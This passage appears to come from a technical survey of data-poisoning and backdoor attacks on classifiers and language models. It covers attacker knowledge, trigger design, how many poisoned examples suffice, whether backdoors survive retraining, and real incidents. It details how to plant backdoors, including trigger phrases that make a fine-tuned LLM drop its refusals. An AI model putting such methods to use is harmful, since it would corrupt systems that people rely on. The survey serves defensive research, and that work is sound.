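| Nothing | Full knowledge | 70% | Full knowledge | 50% |
| Features | Knows 61% of the image | 63% | Knows 60% of the features | 12% |
| Features | Knows 34% of the image | 71% | Knows 20% of the features | 3% |
| Algorithm | Surrogate with fewer layers | 65% | Different training method | 33% |
| Algorithm | Surrogate with fewer neurons | 67% | Different settings | 35% |
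| Instances | Has 70% of the training set | 68% | Has 10% of the training set | 27% |
| Instances | Has 80% of the training set plus other images | 62–69% | Has only other apps from the same source | 21–29% |
| Leverage | Can edit 25–75% of the image | 70–78% | Can edit about 40% of the features | 32% |

Not knowing all the detector's features hindered the malware attacker far more than anything else. Even when the attacker knew 60% of the features, the success rate fell from 50% to 12%, while not knowing the exact algorithm lowered it by only 15 to 17 percentage points. The attacker also couldn't tell from the surrogate that most attacks would fail on the detector. With 20% of the features known, 79% of the attacks worked on the surrogate but only 3% worked on the detector.

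In the image experiments, none of the changes tested made much difference. With only 100 targets, gaps of several percentage points could easily be due to chance, so they are weak evidence that seeing less of an image helps an attacker. The image attacker also had a much easier task than the malware attacker, because it supplied at least an eighth of each poisoned batch. An attacker with such a large share may not need an accurate surrogate model.

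It is unclear how much hidden features would hinder a backdoor, but Suciu and colleagues' results are a reason to test it. A backdoor attacker can build the trigger entirely from features they know about, whereas the StingRay attacker has to overcome everything the detector measures in one existing app. But the hidden features may contain strong evidence of malice that the trigger has to outweigh.

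They also attacked two other systems with full knowledge, and the attacker's leverage over the features made a large difference. Attacks on the exploit-prediction system described earlier, where the attacker can only write tweets, succeeded 6% of the time. Attacks on a system that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach succeeded 63% of the time in one scenario and 5% in another, where the attacker could influence fewer features.

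### Fixed patterns on images

An attacker can also try to backdoor an image classifier without a surrogate. In *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the network, can't change labels and can alter only some of the training images in one class. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, are a common kind of image classifier.) The researchers chose a simple pattern in advance and added it to those images.

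For handwritten digits, the pattern was a ramp that made the background slightly brighter from left to right. When 20% of the target digit's training images carried the ramp, adding it to images of other digits made the network misread them as the target in 77% of cases if the target was 2, but in only 23% if it was 4. With 40% of the images altered, the success rate was between 69% and 91% for the four target digits reported. It fell rapidly when fewer than 20% were altered. Each digit had about 6,000 training images, so altering 20% of them meant changing about 1,200 images, or 2% of the whole training set.

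With 30% of the 4s altered, doubling the ramp's strength in the test images raised success from 67% to 86%. An attacker can often risk the stronger ramp because people are less likely to inspect a deployed model's inputs than its training data.

The attacker still had to know what the images looked like. The ramp suited digits on a plain dark background but didn't work on photographs of traffic signs, so Barni and colleagues switched to a pattern of vertical waves. The waves often had to be rather strong in the test images, and altering more training images hardly helped. The averages for traffic signs cover only the seven classes that were easiest to attack, so they overstate the attack's success. Barni and colleagues could also test a pattern on the target and replace it when it failed, whereas an attacker without access has to choose one without testing it.

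### Knowing only the target class

Later attacks needed far fewer images because the attackers chose their patterns more carefully, which usually required a lot of data. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2023), the attacker knows nothing about the victim's model but can read the entire clean training set and train a surrogate on it. Such access is a strong assumption when the victim is a company that collects data from many sources.

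*Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack for someone who supplies only part of the training data. For example, a person who contributes photographs of themselves to a face-recognition company has plenty of examples of one class, their own face, but may not know who else is in the collection. The attacker has examples of the target class, knows the general task, and can download related images, none of which belong to the classes in the training set.

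The attacker first trains a surrogate on the downloaded images, then briefly fine-tunes it on the target class. They use this surrogate, $f_{\text{sur}}$, to search for a pattern $\delta$ that makes images of the target class look even more typical of it:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \sum_{x \in D_t} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\text{sur}}(x+\delta),\, t\big).$$

Here $D_t$ contains the attacker's examples of target class $t$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the surrogate's error. No pixel may change by more than 16 of 255 brightness levels. The attacker adds the pattern to a few images. After the company has trained its model, the attacker adds the pattern to other images at three times the strength.

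| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of training set | Success of *Narcissus* | Best earlier clean-label attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 25 | 0.05% | 97.4% | 6.0% |
| PubFig (celebrity faces) | 3 | 0.024% | 99.9% | 1.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 50 | 0.05% | 85.8% | 4.0% |

The earlier attacks did badly here, although several of them used training data from every class. Their triggers were chosen arbitrarily, so the network had to learn to associate them with the target class from a handful of images. A *Narcissus* trigger already resembles the target class, so the network has less to learn. Part of its success may therefore be ordinary evasion. The target class for CIFAR-10 was birds, and a pattern that the surrogate classifies as a bird may get the same label from a clean model. Zeng and colleagues report a success rate of only 0.44% for a clean model,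 but it is unclear from their table whether those test images carried the *Narcissus* pattern.

Fine-tuning the surrogate on examples of the target class helped but wasn't essential. When the attacker skipped this step, the surrogate had not been trained on any CIFAR-10 birds, and the attack still succeeded 86% of the time. The attacker used the bird photographs to search for the trigger pattern both with and without fine-tuning.

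An attacker who controlled the labels could also do without much of this knowledge, at least on CIFAR-10. With the same 25 images, an arbitrary patch succeeded 88% of the time when the attacker chose the labels and 2.6% of the time when the labels were unchanged. On Tiny-ImageNet, choosing the labels didn't help, and the patch succeeded less than 1% of the time.

### A trigger designed without any data

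Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, went further and derived a trigger on paper. They considered how clearly a fixed pattern $\delta$ of strength $\alpha$ stands out from the natural variation between images. A standard statistical measure of this is

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^{\top} C^{-1} \delta,$$

where the matrix $C$ records how the pixels of natural images vary together. The measure is largest when the pattern points in a direction where images vary little, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' theoretical result about the best direction for a trigger.

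An attacker without data can't calculate $C$. Yang, Huang and colleagues therefore replaced $C^{-1}$ with a general assumption, that neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness. If $g_i$ is the pattern's value at pixel $i$, between $-1$ and $1$, the attacker then has to maximise

$$\lambda \sum_i g_i^2 + \sum_{i \sim j} w_{ij}\,(g_i - g_j)^2,$$

where the second sum runs over pairs of neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ and the weights $w_{ij}$ are positive. The first sum is largest when every value is $1$ or $-1$, and the second when each pixel has the opposite value from its neighbours. Both conditions hold for a checkerboard of single pixels, whatever the weights are.

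With this trigger, 20 poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000 produced a success rate of 95.7%, although no pixel in the poisoned images changed by more than 10 of 255 brightness levels. On a 100-class selection from ImageNet, 520 poisoned images produced a success rate of over 83%. They made up only 0.4% of the training set but, if the classes are about equal in size, 40% of the target class, a share that few outside contributors could supply.

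The attacker also needs real images of the target class to put the checkerboard on, although designing it requires none. The method depends more on data than the derivation suggests, but someone who contributes their own photographs already has such images.

The derivation relies on a fact about photographs that anyone can know. A list of malware features has no such regularity, because neighboring entries can measure unrelated things, such as file size and number of sections. The closest equivalent is probably the advice to use rare values, but an attacker has to know the feature space to follow it.

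### Surrogates with a different architecture

An attacker who trains a surrogate may not need to match the target's architecture. Zeng and colleagues tried three image networks, ResNet-18, GoogLeNet and EfficientNet-B0, in all nine combinations of surrogate and target on CIFAR-10. The attack's success rate ranged from 82% to 100%. A matching architecture wasn't always best, since an EfficientNet surrogate gave 88% against EfficientNet and the other two gave almost 100%. GoogLeNet, the most accurate classifier of the three, was the best or joint best surrogate against every target. Zeng and colleagues advise attackers to pick the most accurate architecture available and not to worry about matching the target.

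More recent studies have had similar results. Yang, Huang and colleagues tested the checkerboard on convolutional networks and on transformers, a newer architecture that also underlies language models. They included both networks trained from scratch and fine-tuned ones. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, designed an attack for three levels of knowledge. The white-box attacker knows the architecture and has data from the same distribution, the grey-box attacker has similar data but only an approximate idea of the architecture, and the black-box attacker has to use public models and public or synthetic data. All three are data-only. Feng and colleagues report success rates of at least 90% across six architectures with no more than 0.01% of the data poisoned. However, the method relies heavily on relabelling examples near the boundary between two classes, so these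 results are weaker evidence about attackers who can't choose labels.

The result holds less well for text. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), the attacker uses a surrogate only to decide which texts to poison. Texts chosen with any one of three related transformers, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, worked well against all three. Texts chosen with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time, were generally less effective against transformers, most clearly on a collection of film reviews. An attacker may therefore need to know the broad family of the target, as the results on EMBER also suggest, but can often guess it because most companies use a few popular kinds of model.

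### The size of the training set

An outsider rarely knows how many examples a company trains on, so someone who uploads 1,000 files can't tell whether they will make up 1% of the training set or 0.01%. This matters if the attack's success depends on the poisoning rate, but not if it depends only on the number of poisoned examples.

The largest experiments on this question involve language models, which predict the next piece of a text instead of sorting inputs into categories. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). As is common, they trained larger models on more text, from about 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each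 document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the backdoor worked if the model produced gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the rate fell more than twentyfold without any clear effect on success. The number of poisoned documents also mattered much more than the rate when Souly and colleagues trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. This suggests that the attack's success at lower rates was not due only to larger models' tendency to learn from fewer examples.

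Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to what a company does when it updates a model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase was present, and varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed. In a similar test, they used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when it saw a trigger. The attack's success rate passed 80% with somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

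Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the German results. If $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples, then

$$\text{success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}.$$

Solving for $\beta$ gives

$$\beta \approx \frac{1}{\ln(1/0.9)}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(n/2)}{\ln(1/\text{success rate})}\right),$$

so the number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, which is extremely slow. By this formula, a hundredfold increase from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed for 80% success by about 17%. The published constants are rounded and somewhat different formulas would fit the data too, so the trend is more reliable than any exact count.

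How the company trained the model mattered considerably more. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. With 1,000 examples, dividing the learning rate by 16 raised the number the attacker needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. An attacker deciding how many examples to upload would therefore learn more from the company's training settings than from the size of its dataset.

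The order of the data also mattered. The number stayed nearly constant when the poison was scattered at random, as it normally is when a company shuffles its training set, but the attack was mostly ineffective when all the poison came at the beginning of fine-tuning.

### How far this carries over to classifiers

Manoj and Blum's theorem gives some reason to expect the same of classifiers, because the number of poisoned examples that is enough for the attack doesn't depend on the number of clean ones. But both results assume an attacker with a good deal of control. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the attacker decides what text follows the trigger, which is much like choosing the label. The language model can't predict gibberish or German from the rest of the document, so it has to learn the trigger to reduce its error. With a clean-label attack, a classifier can label the attacker's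 files correctly without using the trigger, and it may get better at this as the company collects more ordinary benign files.

Decision trees may also behave differently from neural networks. A tree-building algorithm typically splits the data on whichever feature reduces the total error most. A fixed number of poisoned files accounts for a smaller share of that error as the clean data grow, and a model such as LightGBM makes only a limited number of splits. With enough clean data, it could use all of them on features that matter for many more files than the trigger does. This is a guess based on how the algorithm works, and it would be easy to test.

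The classifier experiments can't show whether an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned files or a fixed share of the training data, because they mostly vary the poison while keeping the amount of clean data fixed. *Narcissus* used 3 poisoned images in a training set of about 12,000, 25 in one of 50,000 and 50 in one of 100,000. These figures don't establish a constant rate, because the datasets also differ in image size, number of classes and variety, and Zeng and colleagues chose the numbers in advance instead of looking for the smallest that worked. A proper test would keep the trigger and the number of poisoned files the same while adding clean files from the same source.

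The answer matters to a company that hopes to protect itself by collecting more data. Suppose the email provider in the earlier example doubles its training set from one million messages to two million. If the attack's success depends on the poisoning rate, the attacker now has to send 4,000 newsletters instead of 2,000. If it depends on the number of poisoned messages, the original 2,000 are still enough, and they are harder to find among twice as many messages.

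## Experiments that follow a backdoor through later updates

Most of the experiments described so far end with the first poisoned version of a classifier. The company will replace that version, perhaps within weeks, and the attacker may be unable to poison the next batch of retraining data. Li and colleagues tested how long backdoors keep working by following several of them through a long series of updates after the poisoning had stopped.

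### Fifteen updates with gradual drift

These experiments used half of the training images of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 to train an initial model and the other half for 15 updates. Each update fine-tuned the current model for five epochs (passes through the data). To imitate drift, the digits were turned by another 4 degrees at every update, and the colours of the CIFAR-10 images were shifted a little further. Without updates, the colour shift lowered accuracy from 92% to 74%. The model was ResNet-9, a small image network, and two larger networks showed the same trends.

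The experiments used three attacks. BadNets adds a small patch to an image, Blend mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, and WaNet warps the image slightly. The attacker chose the labels in all three, so the results don't cover clean-label attacks. By default, the attacker poisoned 10% of a single batch, either the initial training data or the data for the first update.

Li and colleagues measured how long each backdoor lasted by its survivability. If $A_k$ is the attack success rate $k$ updates after the last poisoned one, the survivability at threshold $\gamma$ is

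$$S_\gamma = \max\{k : A_1, \dots, A_k > \gamma\}.$$

Suppose a backdoor works 99% of the time in the poisoned version and 85%, 66%, 52% and 41% of the time after the next four updates. At a threshold of 50%, its survivability is 3. The researchers used that threshold and counted 14 later updates in each case, so the highest possible score was 14. A backdoor that works 45% of the time doesn't count as surviving, though it might be good enough for a malware author who can produce many variants of a program.

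All the backdoors gradually weakened once the poisoning stopped, while accuracy on clean images stayed level. Backdoors planted in the initial training usually outlasted those planted in an update at the same poisoning rate. Li and colleagues think full training embeds a backdoor more broadly in the network. But the initial training also ran for 40 epochs on MNIST and 80 on CIFAR-10, compared with five in an update, so longer exposure to the poison could also explain the difference. An attacker who starts after a classifier's release can usually plant only the shorter-lived kind, at least if the company updates the classifier by fine-tuning it.

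More visible triggers lasted longer. Survivability rose when the researchers enlarged the BadNets patch, strengthened the Blend pattern or increased the WaNet warping. WaNet, whose trigger is the hardest of the three to see, had the lowest survivability. An attacker who wants a lasting backdoor therefore takes a greater risk of discovery.

Larger drift between updates made backdoors fade sooner, probably because the model had to change more to fit the new data. This would help companies whose data change quickly. However, the artificial drift altered every image in the same way. A malware detector is retrained on new malware families alongside much old software that hardly changes, so its weights may move less than one would expect from the overall pace of change.

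### Why more poison can fade sooner

According to the convex analysis, a higher poisoning rate should make a backdoor slower to remove. In the experiments, survivability rose with the poisoning rate up to a point, then fell as the rate increased further, eventually reaching zero for every attack on both datasets.

A likely explanation comes from Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*. They poisoned CIFAR-10 at rates from 0.5% to 20% and then fine-tuned the networks on clean images, without drift. Fine-tuning removed the backdoors well at poisoning rates of 10% or more but mostly failed at lower rates. At the higher rates, retraining only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a label, was enough to bring the attack's success rate below 5%.

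The table shows attack success rates at 1% poisoning. SSBA uses a faint pattern that differs from image to image, and the label-consistent attack is clean-label.

| Attack | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning the whole network | After resetting the last layer and training only the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 99.8% | 3.2% |
| Blend | 98.1% | 82.4% | 8.5% |
| SSBA | 79.5% | 30.2% | 5.6% |
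| Label-consistent | 99.2% | 94.8% | 65.0% |

Min and colleagues plotted the internal features of networks poisoned with Blend. At 10% poisoning, the triggered images formed a separate cluster, so the last layer could learn to treat them differently from real members of the target class. At 1%, the two groups were mixed together, and clean fine-tuning did little to separate them. The last column of the table supports this explanation, because resetting the last layer forces the features to change. The reset lowered clean accuracy by about three percentage points on average. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) gives a similar explanation for a loss of clean accuracy in its own tests, which is that the backdoor was harder to distinguish at 1% poisoning from ordinary features that a network learns easily.

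The convex model cannot represent this effect because it describes poison only as a force that pulls the weights away from a single best point. Feature mixing explains the falling part of the curve. The curve may rise at low rates simply because a weakly planted backdoor starts closer to the 50% threshold and so drops below it sooner.

If this explanation is right, experiments at the default rate of 10% may understate the danger from outsiders. An attacker who can supply only 1% of the data, but still gets the backdoor to work, could create one that is harder to remove by fine-tuning.

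### Removing a backdoor with larger steps

The learning rate affected a backdoor's survivability much more than the length of training did. When Li and colleagues extended each update from five epochs to 20, survivability fell only slightly in most cases. When they raised the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5, it fell to zero for all the attacks. But at the higher rate, the model's accuracy after 15 updates was 91% instead of 99% on MNIST and 60% instead of 92% on CIFAR-10.

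They avoided most of this damage with a schedule called slanted triangular learning rates. Within each update, the learning rate rises linearly from zero to a high maximum, here 0.5, and then falls linearly back to zero. The large steps presumably move the weights out of the region where the backdoor works, and the small ones at the end let the model settle on an accurate solution. In most cases, a single clean update with this schedule pushed the backdoor below the 50% threshold. Clean accuracy after 15 updates was 99% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10, a loss of about one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and none on MNIST.

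The measure takes little effort for a company that fine-tunes a neural network, but these tests covered only three attacks on small images, and the attacker chose the labels. It also has no obvious equivalent for decision-tree models such as LightGBM. Updating such a model without retraining it from scratch typically means adding new trees to the old ones. Any old splits on the trigger remain, and the new trees would have to outweigh them.

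### Poisoning several updates

Li and colleagues confirmed that an attacker who can poison enough of every batch can keep a backdoor working indefinitely. They also found that poisoning two or five updates usually made a backdoor last longer after the attacker stopped, though the effect varied with the attack and the dataset. With the triangular schedule, survivability stayed at zero even after five poisoned updates.

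Other experiments on repeated poisoning come from continual learning, which trains one model on a sequence of tasks, often with new classes in each, and tries to stop it from forgetting the earlier ones. In *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) poisoned 5% of the data in every task. The attacker added a small white square to each poisoned image and chose its label. The figures below are attack success rates after the last task, averaged over test images from all tasks. All four methods store some old examples. DER++ and ER-ACE train on them again, while GEM and A-GEM use them to block changes that would worsen performance on earlier tasks.

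| Method | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER++ | 33.6% | 40.7% | 22.1% |
| ER-ACE | 52.1% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| GEM | 47.2% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| A-GEM | 14.2% | 44.9% | 46.5% |

Poisoning every task evidently didn't guarantee a strong backdoor. The differences between methods are less reliable, because each figure comes from a single run and some of the results are odd. On CIFAR-100, for example, a model updated by plain fine-tuning had a clean accuracy of 39% without poison and 74% with it. Lin and colleagues also kept the main part of the network frozen, which limited where the network could store the trigger. A company's malware detector normally keeps the same two classes across updates, so a later poisoned batch would reinforce the backdoor more directly than a task with new classes does.

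### Poison that stays in the archive

Survivability is measured from when the poisoning stops, but a company that retrains from scratch on its whole archive keeps training on the old poisoned data. Each version learns the backdoor again rather than inheriting it and then forgetting it. The triangular schedule would not help, because training already starts from random weights.

Only the poisoning rate changes. In the earlier case, 1,000 of 600,000 files were poisoned. If each later update adds 100,000 clean files, the rate falls from 0.17% to about 0.06% after ten more updates. That would weaken the backdoor only if its success depends on the rate and not on the number of poisoned files.

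If a company finds the poisoned files in its archive, deleting them and retraining from scratch removes the backdoor completely, but if it fine-tunes the existing model instead, the backdoor can remain in the weights. Many companies might also discard old data to keep up with drift. If a company retrains from scratch every month on the latest 12 monthly batches, a single poisoned batch affects 12 consecutive versions of the model, and the effect is gone in the next version.

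Checking old labels again would do little against a clean-label attack, because the attacker's files really are harmless.

A direct test would be to poison one batch, leave it in the training data, and retrain from scratch at each of several updates. None of the experiments discussed here did this. The closest used a replay buffer, a small store of old examples that the company mixes into each round of fine-tuning. *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* (2026) argues that poison in such a store is especially persistent because the model is trained on it again at each update. An attacker might also influence which examples the company keeps.

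Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, attacked a network intrusion detector through its buffer of stored examples. They trained the detector in four stages on CICIDS2017, a public traffic dataset, and stored 1%, 5% or 10% of the examples from each class in the buffer. The trigger was a pattern in the time between packets, which an attacker can control by pacing the traffic. They added this pattern to some of the stored examples and labelled those examples benign. Overall accuracy was 99.9% with the smallest buffer and 97.8% with the largest, and the reported attack success rate was generally between 95% and 100%.

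However, these results are weak evidence about archived poison. The attacker could edit the stored examples, which an outside contributor can't do. The attacker also inserted new poison after each stage, so the poisoning was repeated. After the first stage, all benign examples came from the buffer rather than from new traffic, which gave the attacker unusual influence over what the model learned to classify as benign.

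The success rates are estimates. Three of the nine exceed 100%, and one reaches 220%. Ariffin and colleagues counted the extra errors compared with a clean model and divided them by the number of newly triggered examples. Ordinary variation between models could inflate the rate when there were as few as 20 such examples, and triggers left in the test set from earlier stages inflated it further.

### Methods that resist forgetting

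If an update method protects what a model has already learned, it may protect a backdoor too. Lin and colleagues describe how this could happen in three kinds of continual learning. Replay may train the model again on stored poisoned examples, penalties on changing important weights may preserve the weights that carry the backdoor, and a system that freezes a separate module after each task may freeze the backdoor with it.

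In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks, poisoned the first and trained on the rest without poison. They report that three ordinary backdoor attacks (BadNets, a clean-label attack and an attack with a varying trigger) failed within a few tasks. They illustrate this with a single photograph of a dog, which the model began to classify correctly again. However, with one training method that resists forgetting, BadNets had an average success rate of 75% over the five tasks. Even if it began at 100%, it must have averaged about 69% after the other four.

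Guo, Kumar and Tourani's own two attacks lasted much better, but both require more than changing the training data. In one, the attacker changes the code that calculates the training loss. In the other, the attacker controls the training of one task and writes the backdoor into the weights that matter most for that task, because those weights tend to change little in later training. The second attack succeeded 82% to 95% of the time across six continual learning methods. When they put the backdoor into randomly chosen neurons instead, it failed from the second task onwards. An attacker who can only change the data can't choose where the network stores the trigger, which may be why the ordinary attacks were less durable.

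Salish and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS*, applied a similar idea to connected devices such as industrial sensors. Their attacker controls a few devices that send training data to a central anomaly detector. The detector uses synaptic intelligence, a method that estimates how much each weight mattered for earlier tasks and discourages changes to the important ones. A second network generates triggers designed to move the weights in the same direction as normal data, so that the detector comes to treat triggered data as normal.

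Salish and Kuniyilh tested this on CIC-IDS-2018, with triggers in 5% to 25% of the normal training data. At 20%, the detector's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.93 on clean data, compared with 0.94 without poison. On triggered data it was about 0.7, which they count as a success. An F1 score can't be converted directly into an attack success rate, and they didn't measure whether the backdoor survived a later clean update. The attacker needs to see the loss on each training example and the changes in the detector's weights, which the trigger generator learns from. Someone who controls a few sensors would rarely have access to either.

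### Triggers designed to last

An attacker who can shape a model before its release has more options. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026), the attacker plants a backdoor in a language model, publishes the model and has no influence over what users do with it. The researchers fine-tuned three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on clean examples of the poisoned task, judging the sentiment of film reviews. The success rate of a plain trigger made of rare words fell from 100% to 70% in one model, from 46% to zero in another and from 87% to 4% in the third.

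Their own attack, P-Trojan, chooses trigger words that clean training is less likely to erase. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the loss on clean examples and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on triggered ones. A small training step on clean data with learning rate $\eta$ changes the backdoor's loss by about

$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\, g_b \cdot g_c.$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the clean task also strengthens the backdoor. Cui and colleagues measured this similarity on the model's internal representation of the words, not on its weights. In one model, the similarity was 0.20 for the plain trigger and 0.60 for the optimised one. The approximation is only a rough guide, because the plain trigger faded even though its similarity was also positive. On all three models, P-Trojan's triggers still worked 100% of the time after clean fine-tuning.

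Success rates for the optimised trigger remained at 99% to 100% after further training on mathematics and programming, but that result depended on replay, which mixes data from the original task into the new training. In the model with 1.5 billion parameters, success was 67% after ordinary fine-tuning on the new tasks and 100% when the researchers mixed in clean film reviews, which contained no trigger. The reviews helped the model retain the original task, and the optimised trigger apparently relied on the same features. Replaying clean data can therefore prolong some backdoors, although a plain trigger whose success rate had already fallen to zero in that model did not recover.

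*Anchoring Bias* (2026) describes an attacker who cannot access the victim's later data or learning algorithm and so simulates the updates. The attacker fine-tunes an image-and-text model on other clean tasks, observes which features activated by the trigger survive, and adjusts the attack to rely on them.

A data-only attacker could try either approach on a surrogate model and upload only the resulting examples. It is not yet known whether the trigger would then last in a different model. If it does not, knowledge of the target could be more useful for keeping a backdoor than for planting one.

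### Knowing when and how the company updates

An attacker who knows the update schedule can get the poison into the right batch and use the trigger while it still works. Suppose a backdoor has a survivability of 3, so it works in the poisoned version and the next three. If the company updates every 13 weeks, the attacker has 52 weeks to use it. If the company updates daily, the attacker has four days. The attacker could also add more poison shortly before the backdoor is due to fade, instead of poisoning every batch and risking discovery each time.

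Knowing how the company updates its classifier may be even more useful to the attacker. If the company retrains from scratch on a permanent archive, one successful upload could keep the backdoor in place for years. If it fine-tunes only on new data, the attacker will probably have to poison that data again, and if it also uses a high peak learning rate, even several poisoned updates may not leave a lasting backdoor.

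Some experiments have varied the timing of an attack, but the attacker always had the necessary access or information. Guo, Kumar and Tourani started their attack at different tasks and found that the choice of task made little difference. On digits, with one method that protects important weights, the attack's success rate stayed between 89% and 99%. But their attacker controlled the training of the chosen task. In *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (2022), the attacker can poison a later, unrelated task at any convenient time.

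*Catastrophic Learning* (2026) shows how information about future data could help an attacker, though its attack has no trigger and so isn't a backdoor. The attacker labels images of the digit 2 as 9 before the model has seen any real nines, which interferes with learning the real ones later. The attacker needs to know that nines are coming but doesn't need to know the learning algorithm.

None of these experiments compared an attacker who knew the retraining schedule with one who had to guess. A simple test would give both the same number of poisoned files. The informed attacker would put them all into one batch, and the other would spread them evenly over a year. The informed attacker wouldn't necessarily do better, because poisoning several updates and using a lower poisoning rate can each make a backdoor last longer. An attacker who can query the released classifier might not need the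 schedule, since a drop in the trigger's success rate would show when to upload more files.

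## Evidence from deployed systems and from surveys of practitioners

Poisoning experiments usually start with the poisoned data already in the training set. A real attacker must first get the data into the company's pipeline, and the company must then train on it. Accounts of real attacks often merge three claims: that the attacker's data entered the pipeline, that it changed the model, and that it installed a backdoor. These claims need separate evidence because each can be true without the next. The first is fairly easy to check, because uploads and user reports leave records. Checking the second requires comparing the model with one trained without the attacker's data, and checking the third requires finding a trigger that works only on the poisoned model.

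### Early attacks on spam filters

Many spam filters in the early 2000s were Bayesian, meaning they counted how often each word appeared in spam and in legitimate email and combined the counts into a probability that a message was spam. Spammers responded by padding their messages with words common in legitimate email.

At a conference at MIT in 2004, John Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on POPFile, a Bayesian spam filter. The first added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the second, each message contained a remote image that revealed to the sender whether the message had arrived. Graham-Cumming trained a second filter on this feedback and, after sending 10,000 messages to a single user, found a few words that would get spam through. Both attacks were closer to evasion than to poisoning, because they changed the spam rather than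 the filter, but together they are an early sign of how much feedback can help an attacker.

Stern, Mason and Shepherd came closer to poisoning that year, when they added common English words to the spam on which they trained and tested a filter. Its precision, the share of messages marked as spam that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. In 2005, however, Lowd and Meek found that retraining defeated every attack they tried, even when the new training data contained the attack messages. This is presumably because those messages were correctly labelled as spam, so the filter learned to associate the added words with spam.

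Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) recommended retraining regularly and denying spammers any feedback. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* later showed that retraining is itself a risk, since an attacker with access to only 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, another Bayesian filter, useless. Researchers ran all of these attacks themselves, so the results are not evidence that spammers had poisoned a filter in use.

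### False reports to Gmail

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports first-hand evidence from Google's anti-abuse staff that spammers have tried to mislead Gmail's classifier. Some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", and Google recorded at least four large-scale attempts of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018.

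A Gmail user's report works as a label, so a spammer who controls enough accounts can send spam to them and then mislabel it. Accounts are easy to get because black-market forums routinely sell them. The spammer doesn't need to know Gmail's features or algorithms, which would be hard to work out because Gmail combines a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep neural network and some undisclosed techniques.

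The false reports reached Google, but Bursztein does not say how many of them Google used for training or whether any version of the filter got worse. In the same article, he recommends limiting how much any small group of users can contribute to the training data and comparing each new classifier with the old one before release. If Google followed this advice, many of the false reports may have had little effect.

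The spammers' aim was also broader than a backdoor. They were trying to shift the general boundary between spam and legitimate mail, which Bursztein calls model skewing. A spammer could use the same reports to plant a trigger by putting an unusual footer in every mislabelled message, but Bursztein mentions no such pattern.

### Ransomware variants on VirusTotal

*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that MITRE still updates, includes a case from malware detection. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. An unknown uploader had used a freely available tool to generate variants of one piece of ransomware, and had uploaded many samples to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples all had the same compile time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. Most of the variants wouldn't run, but several antivirus vendors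 began to classify them as members of the family.

This is good evidence that an outsider's files entered a source of training data and were labelled there. MITRE also concludes that the variants poisoned the data used to train vendors' models to recognise the family, but the evidence that any model was affected is much weaker. The vendors' products may have flagged the variants because the variants still resembled the original, which requires no retraining, and MITRE gives no measurements of a detector before and after the uploads. It also lists no references for the case.

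The variants are an odd choice for hiding malware, because they were labelled "malicious". A detector trained on them might raise false alarms on broken files or become worse at recognising the real family, but the labels would not teach it to treat ransomware as harmless. The uploader's motive is unknown and may have been only to test the tool.

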